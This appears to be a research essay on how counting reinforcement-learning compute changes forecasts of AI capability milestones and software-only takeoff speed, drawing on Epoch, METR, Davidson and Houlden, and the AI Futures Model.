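| RL compute at the start, relative to pretraining | RL grows tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 12 months |
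|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 | 15 | 20 | 90 |
| 1% | 7 | 10 | 13 | 60 |
| 10% | 4 | 5 | 7 | 30 |

The last column shows how much the argument for an early slowdown depends on fast RL scaling. Epoch's estimate of three to five months comes mainly from one pair of models, o1 and o3.

The total gain from closing the gap in RL compute doesn't depend on how fast it closes. If an OOM of RL is worth a third of an OOM of pretraining, closing a 2-OOM gap is worth 0.67 OOM of pretraining whether it takes seven months or five years. Faster scaling produces the same gain in less time, so the trend looks steeper and then slows more sharply.

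In 2025, Epoch AI estimated from the few public figures that RL compute at the frontier was probably less than three OOMs behind the largest training runs. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra had each used over 10²³ FLOP for RL, and the largest training runs had used over 10²⁶. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed in May 2025 that, with the chips they already had, developers could use about 30 times as much RL compute as OpenAI had used for o3. That is 1.5 OOMs, or about seven months at the pace above. He thought the immediate limit was a shortage of useful RL environments, which developers were quickly fixing.

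Both estimates put the end of the runway between late 2025 and the end of 2026. xAI's slide for Grok 4 and Cursor's statement about Composer 1.5 suggest that those two developers reached it on schedule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published enough for outsiders to check whether they did too. If the argument is right, progress should have slowed noticeably in 2026 unless something else sped it up.

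### From growth rates to dates

In the earlier example, a developer raised RL compute to match pretraining compute in the first period, then doubled both in the second. Suppose each period is one year and a milestone is 3 OOMs of effective compute away. A forecaster who uses the generic formula expects 0.67 OOMs a year and predicts the milestone in 4.5 years. The true rate is 0.40 OOMs a year, so reaching it takes 7.5 years.

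That example exaggerated the difference by leaving out real improvements in software. The last column adds a threefold improvement every year, which all the forecasters measure correctly.

| Formula | Forecast growth (OOMs a year) | Years to the milestone | Years if software also improves threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 0.97 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Generic compute | 0.67 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
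| Separate input, correct exchange rate (⅓) | 0.40 | 7.5 | 3.4 |
| Separate input, wrong exchange rate (½) | 0.12 | 25 | 5.0 |

Including software progress reduces the generic formula's error from three years to ten months. The forecaster who models RL separately and overvalues it still makes the worst forecast.

The generic formula doesn't always give dates that are too early. The error changes direction in three situations:

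- Developers find better ways to do RL. If new methods add 0.27 OOM a year, which is a little less than a doubling, the 4.5-year forecast turns out to be right. If they add more, it is too late.
- The forecaster uses a trend from before RL. Pretraining that doubles every year gives 0.30 OOM a year, so the milestone seems ten years away when it is 7.5.
- RL compute already exceeds pretraining compute. A forecaster who watches a developer scale up only RL from that point will infer that software is getting worse. In the earlier case, software appeared to lose 0.41 OOM while compute was set to add 0.30, so the milestone would never arrive.

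The second situation resembles a real choice, because forecasters have to decide whether to extrapolate from data before or after 2024.

### The 2024 acceleration

Growth in Epoch's Capabilities Index sped up around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Epoch AI also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The release of o1-preview came between these dates, in September.

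Scaling up RL may have given a single step up, after which progress will return to its old pace from a higher level, or it may have made progress lastingly faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, works out the first case. It assumes that time horizons double every 3.5 months in the fast period and every 7 months on the older trend. Two years at the fast pace then give almost seven doublings instead of three and a half, which makes horizons about ten times longer than on the older trend. That gain equals two years of progress at the old pace. The post forecasts the slowdown for 2026 or 2027, when RL would take up a sizable share of compute spending.

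Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well curves of different shapes predicted four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, an index of maths benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They checked how well each curve predicted the following months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

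In data up to April 2026, progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

An older table of Epoch's scores shows the same pattern. Scores rose about 6 points a year between two non-reasoning models, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 137.2 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. They rose about 16 points a year between two reasoning models, from 135.2 for o1-preview in September 2024 to 154.0 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The o1-preview model also scored 6 points higher than the GPT-4o version from the month before, about a year's progress at the slower rate. Each score has an error of several points, and different endpoints would give somewhat different rates.

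WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch says this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use tools, a setting that recent RL hasn't focused on. This suggests that RL helped cause the acceleration elsewhere. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

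In the same months, developers also scaled up inference and models began to write out their reasoning, so Epoch's split between the two kinds of model can't isolate the effect of RL. It also can't show whether the steeper slope will last. A runway would produce the same jump and steep slope while RL compute is catching up, so the two readings predict different trends only after that.

### What 2026 favours

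Epoch fixes the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, so it remains a convenient starting point when Epoch recalculates the other scores. By November 2026 the best score was 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends. That is a rise of 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year. If RL had caused a single step that ended around the start of 2026, the index should have risen by closer to 8 points a year since then.

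The evidence for a slowdown is thinner. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noted that the 80% time horizon seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly while developers scaled up RL, and return to its earlier slope after o3. The 50% horizon didn't show this pattern. Another commenter wanted to see more models before drawing a conclusion, and a third suggested that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% figures. METR's tasks are now too easy to settle the question, because the best models had passed 16 hours by April and METR considers horizons above that unreliable.

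Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index rose faster than Epoch's in early 2026. Benjamin Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while maths drives more of the progress at the top of Epoch's. If so, Anthropic's index also contains more of the tasks that developers train on with RL.

How big the speed-up looks on Anthropic's index depends on where one breaks the trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that with a break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With a break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, because the second line then consists almost entirely of the jump to Claude Mythos Preview. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step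 at Mythos, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out because they continue the steeper line.

METR included those unreleased models in its assessment of Anthropic and estimated that progress was about twice its historical rate. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause.

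METR's statement covers total training compute, which doesn't change when a developer moves chips from pretraining to RL, so it is weaker evidence about RL than it seems. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025. RL could be among them, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

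The estimate is also not robust. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's caveats: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

The second caveat to the runway argument should be reversed. Developers were scaling up RL fastest during METR's comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025, so progress in that period should have been unusually fast. Progress in 2026 was faster still. For the tasks these indexes measure, this is fairly strong evidence against the idea that progress would fall back to its old rate once RL caught up with pretraining.

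It is weaker evidence about RL itself. The runway may have been longer than Epoch AI thought, in which case a slowdown is still to come. Or it may have ended on time, just as AI assistance took over as the source of extra growth. Epoch AI had also warned in 2025 that better data and algorithms might explain most of the progress in reasoning models, in which case slower compute growth would matter less. In either of these last two cases, a slowdown may not come.

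### Dates in the next few years

Forecasts that extrapolate a recent trend depend on whether the trend lasts. The table shows when the 50% time horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours), starting from 16 hours in April 2026. The fast trend doubles the horizon every 129 days, the rate METR measures for the period since 2023, and the slow trend doubles it every seven months.

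| Horizon | Fast trend continues | Fast until the end of 2026, then slow | Slow from April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | mid-2027 | autumn 2027 | early 2028 |
| One working year | autumn 2028 | late 2029 | spring 2030 |

For a milestone a few doublings away, the dates in the three columns differ by at most nine months. For one that needs seven doublings, they differ by more than a year and a half. The choice therefore matters more for forecasts of an Automated Coder than for forecasts of the next generation of models. A forecaster who counts RL's gains as software progress will tend to expect the dates in the first column. One who models RL separately and thinks the runway has ended needs some other source of growth to justify those dates.

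Kokotajlo's dates are similarly sensitive. In April 2026 he and Lifland dropped most of their allowance for a slowdown, and the data so far support that decision.

The same disagreement now extends to the 2026 speed-up. According to Globaia's summary, writers at the publication Scheme think a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a self-reinforcing loop does. If the jump came from one larger training run and the lasting speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5 times, they expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027.

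### Dates after compute growth slows

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that total compute can't keep growing at its present rate indefinitely. He calculates that rate from the largest training systems. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100 chips, and by his estimate the site that Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2026. That is about 160 times as much computing power after four years, or growth of 3.55 times a year.

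Most of this growth comes from spending. Nesov estimates that the cost of the largest system grows 2.35-fold a year, to about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He considers the first figure barely plausible and the second impossible unless AI has become far more useful by then. Without growth in spending, compute grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. He estimates that training systems will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take until around 2050.

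Commenters disputed the size of the slowdown but mostly accepted that one was coming. One multiplied expected growth in chip production by expected improvements in chips and got annual growth of 1.56 times instead of 1.4. Another expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, which would make chips cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would take less than three years off his 22-year estimate.

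A slowdown in compute growth also takes time to slow AI progress. One commenter expected that if compute growth slowed a lot by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use larger systems and algorithmic progress on a fixed stock of chips runs out slowly. Greenblatt gives a similar lag of two to three years in his Redwood Research essay.

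The leading companies showed no sign of the slowdown in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that compute spending is growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI. Across the industry, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5x a year. Spending may be growing faster than compute, though, because the price of renting an Nvidia H100 rose 50% in about half a year (Wiblin 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*).

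The way a forecaster counts RL matters most after such a slowdown. The table uses Nesov's rates, in which compute grows 3.55 times a year for three years and 1.4 times a year after that. As before, RL and pretraining grow together, an OOM of RL is worth a third of an OOM of pretraining, and software improves threefold a year.

| Formula | Years to a milestone 3 OOMs away | Years to a milestone 6 OOMs away |
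|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Generic compute | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| Separate input, correct exchange rate | 2.5 | 6.5 |

The forecasts for the nearer milestone differ by at most nine months, and all fall before compute growth slows. For the farther milestone, they differ by almost three years. As in the Automated Coder example, crediting RL's gains to software hides much of the slowdown. All three probably give dates that are too early, because software research also needs compute for experiments.

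Nesov gives another reason why RL will matter more by then. A sparse model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, could make good use of 1,400 trillion tokens of text if trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 or 2029. That is far more text than exists, and he thinks repeating 100 trillion tokens 14 times probably wouldn't work well. Developers would have to use the compute for something else, and RL is the obvious candidate. The benefit would depend on whether RL adds abilities or only draws out existing ones, a question Nesov expected to be mostly settled by 2028.

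Ord expects an appreciable slowdown sooner, from 2027. In October 2025 he thought that one more tenfold increase in RL beyond GPT-5 would end cheap RL scaling, and that later gains would have to come from inference or much larger training runs. If he is right about RL's exchange rate, forecasters should expect slower growth than was measured in 2025. Progress in 2026 doesn't contradict this, but it means anyone who expects a slowdown in 2027 now has to explain why AI's help with research won't make up for it.

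### Conclusions that hardly change

In some forecasts, other uncertainties matter much more than how RL compute is counted. If effective compute grows by one OOM a year, GATE's range for the compute requirement alone spans eight years, while counting an RL stage as large as pretraining moves the date by only about four months. The treatment of RL is also a minor factor in Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach, as long as the forecaster keeps the older software estimates in those models.

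Forecasts for near milestones depend little on how RL compute is counted. If a milestone is at most one order of magnitude of effective compute away, and effective compute is growing more than tenfold a year, no reasonable counting method can shift the forecast date by more than a few months.

Each formula includes total compute or pretraining compute, so they all predict that if developers haven't reached a milestone before compute growth slows around 2030, covering the remaining distance will take longer than it would today.

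## How the choice changes forecasts of takeoff speed

Forecasts of arrival dates include growth in both compute and software, so a forecaster who credits RL's gains to the wrong one still gets some of the growth right. The same mistake matters more in forecasts of a software-only takeoff, where the stock of chips is fixed and AI can improve only through what the forecaster has counted as software progress.

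The developer in the earlier example raised RL compute to match pretraining compute in one year while its software improved threefold. The table shows forecasts for the following year, in OOMs of effective compute, for two cases, one in which the developer doubles both kinds of compute and one in which it gets no more chips.

| Formula | Compute doubles | No more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 1.45 | 1.15 |
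| Generic compute | 1.15 | 0.85 |
| Separate input, correct exchange rate | 0.88 | 0.48 |

The generic formula overestimates growth by about 30% while compute doubles and by almost 80% once the number of chips is fixed. A takeoff model can magnify this error because it multiplies past software growth by the speed-up from AI researchers. The model may also use past growth to estimate whether progress will keep accelerating.

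### The return to software research

Takeoff modellers use r for the return to software research. They count research input cumulatively, so 200 people working for a year provide twice the input of 100 people. If r is 2, doubling the cumulative input makes software four times as efficient.

The threshold is 1 because, once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles a developer's research labour on the same chips. The extra labour makes the next doubling faster if r is above 1, while progress continues but slows if r is below 1.

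Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate this loop with compute held constant. They start from AI that can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Each run draws its settings from wide ranges:

| Setting | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
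| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| OOMs of improvement left before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, how many times the pace doubles if parallel research labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The time that software takes to double then changes by this rule:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

At the median settings, each doubling at first takes about 3% less time than the one before. The model lowers r steadily to zero at the limits of software. Starting from 1.2, r falls below 1 after about 1.8 orders of magnitude of improvement, and progress slows from then on.

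Davidson and Houlden conclude that a software-only takeoff has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. They measure years at the recent pace of all AI progress and assume that software provided half of that progress, so three years of AI progress equals six years of software progress. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

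### If part of the software growth was really RL compute

When research input grows steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. Suppose a forecaster estimated an r of 1.2 from recent data, but a third of the measured software growth came from developers putting more compute into RL. The correct value would be 1.2 × ⅔ = 0.8, which is below the threshold, so a takeoff that seemed likely to accelerate would instead slow down from the start.

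Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the recent pace of software progress would be wrong too. They assume that software has been doubling every three months, but the doubling time would become four and a half months. The table shows the results of their equations for the first year of the takeoff, with the other settings at their medians.

| Correction | r | Recent software doubling time | AI progress in the first year |
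|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 3 months | 3.2 years' worth |
| r only | 0.8 | 3 months | 1.9 years' worth |
| Both | 0.8 | 4.5 months | 1.6 years' worth |

The correction halves the first year's progress, but a takeoff still occurs because research starts out eight times faster than before and takes a while to slow down, even with r below 1. The correction has a larger effect on later years, since in the corrected case each doubling takes at least 5% longer than the last.

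### Which data the estimate of r uses

Davidson and Houlden didn't estimate r from recent data, however. They started with a figure for image recognition and adjusted it five times:

| Step | r after the step | Could RL compute have inflated it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 | No |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 | Hardly |
| Post-training methods also improve models | 4 | Yes |
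| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | No |
| Researchers can't exploit ever larger hardware | 1.7 | No |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 | No |

The starting figure comes from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which used a 2022 study of image recognition. The study's data predate reasoning models, so they can't include gains from scaling up RL on reasoning tasks.

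These estimates of r have other weaknesses. For image recognition, Epoch AI had only one average growth rate for software efficiency, and it measured research input by counting how many people wrote relevant papers. Its best data, on the chess program Stockfish, gave an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate for RL itself was above 1, but it used 2021 data on how much experience a program needs to learn, not how much compute it needs. Epoch concluded that the evidence for a software-only takeoff wasn't strong.

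The remaining step, for post-training, multiplies r by 1.45. Davidson and Houlden mention o1 as an example of what post-training methods can do, but they give no calculation for the 1.45. Removing the step lowers the final estimate of r from 1.2 to 0.83, almost the same as in the case where a third of software growth was really RL compute.

Removing the whole post-training boost would go too far, because post-training also includes better prompting and better software around the model, which need little training compute. The final estimate of r stays above 1 if at least 46% of the boost is real software improvement. The last step of the estimate assumes that the takeoff starts around 2030, after developers have used up some of the easier improvements. Without that step, r is 1.7, or 1.2 if the post-training boost is also left out.

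Davidson and Houlden also estimated r using only reductions in the cost of running a model, and got 1 to 2. RL compute can hardly have inflated this estimate, because the gains come from methods such as storing a model's numbers less precisely.

RL compute is a limited problem for Davidson and Houlden's r, but a larger one for a forecaster who updates r with recent measurements of language models. RL compute also affects their three-month doubling time. They took Epoch's estimate of eight or nine months, shortened it to six to allow for post-training, and halved that because they measure software by how much research labour it provides. Without the post-training allowance, the doubling time would be a little over four months. They acknowledge that they don't separate gains from pretraining, post-training and inference, but they don't think this biases the results in either direction.

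### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project asks more narrowly whether better research taste alone could keep progress accelerating after AI has automated all AI research, with no additional chips and no further gains in coding. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters, research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, so progress keeps accelerating.

According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in the median case each doubling of AI's speed-up of research takes 20% longer than the last. The formula behind this is

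2^(β / m − 1) = 2^(0.315 / 0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

β measures how much harder research gets as software improves, and m is how many times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles. Each doubling takes less time than the last only if m is larger than β.

RL could distort β through the estimate of software growth in 2024. If software and research effort both grow steadily, β in the model equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of software, so overestimating software growth makes β too low. If a third of the 2024 growth was really RL compute, and β came from this ratio, the correct β would be 0.47 instead of 0.315. Each doubling would then take almost 90% longer than the last, instead of 20% longer. The announcement describes the group's estimate of how research effort becomes software efficiency as fairly aggressive.

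The value of m is also uncertain. The group estimated it from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human performance on various measures. If those measures include maths or coding, where developers have concentrated their RL, AI may have passed through the human range faster on them than it will on research taste, because it is hard to write a program that grades a choice of research direction. But if RL teaches general reasoning that carries over to judging experiments, m could be about right.

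This choice affects the AI Futures Model less than a strict software-only model because compute in the AI Futures Model keeps growing during the takeoff. Most simulations don't meet the condition for acceleration through research taste alone, yet many still reach superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task) within a few years. In the median run with Lifland's settings, superintelligence arrives about five years after the Automated Coder.

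RL can also change takeoff speed by changing when takeoff starts. One user of the model first assumed that each doubling of the time horizon gets 10% easier, then assumed that it doesn't get easier. The forecast time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to over four. One of the model's builders tested this and concluded that the main reason was probably that takeoff began later, when compute was growing more slowly. So if RL temporarily steepened the time-horizon trend, the model would forecast a takeoff that is too fast as well as too early.

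METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a simplified version of the model that extends current rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress. It needs neither full automation of coding nor superhuman research taste. In most simulations, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035, a gain of 3 to 7 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If a third of those OOMs were a mistake caused by RL, the remaining gain would still be very large, at 2 to 4.7 OOMs.

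### What automated researchers could do with fixed chips

The examples so far have assumed that gains from RL stop when compute stops growing, but there are several reasons to think that some would continue.

RL needs tasks and graders as well as chips. If a shortage of good tasks limits RL, as Greenblatt believed in 2025, AI researchers could relieve it without extra hardware. Kokotajlo expects AI to be able to build new RL environments quickly and train on them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time gain, whereas developers can probably keep producing post-training data and automate much of the work. In that case, some of the growth attributed to RL compute came from better tasks, and a forecaster would be right to expect that growth to continue. The main difficulty is that models have to attempt the new tasks, which uses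 the same fixed supply of chips.

A developer can also get a one-time gain by moving chips from pretraining to RL. The table shows the gain from moving to the best split, in OOMs of pretraining compute, assuming that a FLOP costs the same in either stage and the exchange rate is constant.

| RL share of training before the move | If 3 OOMs of RL are worth one of pretraining | If 1.5 OOMs are |
|---|---|---|
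| 1% | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.01 |

In the bottom row, the gain comes from moving chips back to pretraining. Developers that already use a lot of RL would gain almost nothing by changing the split. Even the largest number in the table is small compared with the 6 to 16 OOMs that Davidson and Houlden think remain.

Chips outside training are a larger reserve. Experiments use most of a developer's research compute, so OpenAI could in principle have made its final training runs in 2024 up to ten times larger by giving up those experiments. But automated researchers also need compute to run. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

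The most lasting gain would come from better software. If AI researchers reduce the compute needed to run models, each chip can generate more RL attempts, so effective RL compute can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. The separate input formula already includes this effect, because S multiplies both P and R.

However, AI may improve some parts of training much faster than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts larger gains in work whose results are easy to check, such as making inference faster, than in designing new architectures. If two necessary steps each use half of the compute, cutting one to zero only halves the total. If automated researchers were much better at improving RL than pretraining, progress would speed up for a while and then stall until they could improve pretraining too.

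A takeoff could also be narrow, with AI research accelerating while progress on work that is hard to grade lags behind. For the loop to continue, AI needs to get better only at improving algorithms, and many such improvements are easy to check, which makes them good tasks for RL. Davidson and Houlden use a single measure of ability, which can't show this case.

### How strong the feedback loop is now

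*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists published in September 2026, tries to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Progress accelerates without more people or chips if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability > 1

The return to research plays the same role as r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing software growth by growth in research input. They take both to be threefold a year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index and estimate the effect of software on capability at 6.5. The condition then holds if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

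To estimate the actual effect, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Even if that figure is right and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no speed-up, the productivity gain is about 9% per point. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high, and concludes that progress isn't yet accelerating by itself but that the feedback loop seems to be getting stronger.

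This conclusion depends on the estimate of software growth, which in turn depends on how forecasters count RL. The paper uses threefold growth a year, from the study of pretraining up to 2023, but it also lists two estimates for the whole development process, 3.5 and 10 times a year. The table shows the threshold for each estimate, assuming the same growth in research input.

| Software growth a year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point | Does 9% meet it? |
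|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | No |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% | No |
| 10 times, if a third of the OOMs are really RL compute (4.6 times) | 1.4 | 11% | No |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | Yes |

On these numbers, the loop is strong enough if software improves more than about sevenfold a year. A tenfold improvement would mean it is already strong enough, unless more than about 15% of that improvement, measured in OOMs, is really growth in RL compute.

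The tenfold figure is also hard to combine with the paper's other inputs. It describes a more recent period, when research input was probably growing much faster than threefold a year because companies were running many more AI coders. If research input also grew tenfold a year, the return would again be 1 and the threshold 15%. However, the 9% figure is an average since early 2025, and each point on the index may now add more than it did then.

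Cunningham and colleagues note that RL scaling laws are still largely unpublished and ask AI companies to disclose how much post-training compute their models use. Forecasters could use those figures to estimate how much of the tenfold growth would continue if developers got no more chips.
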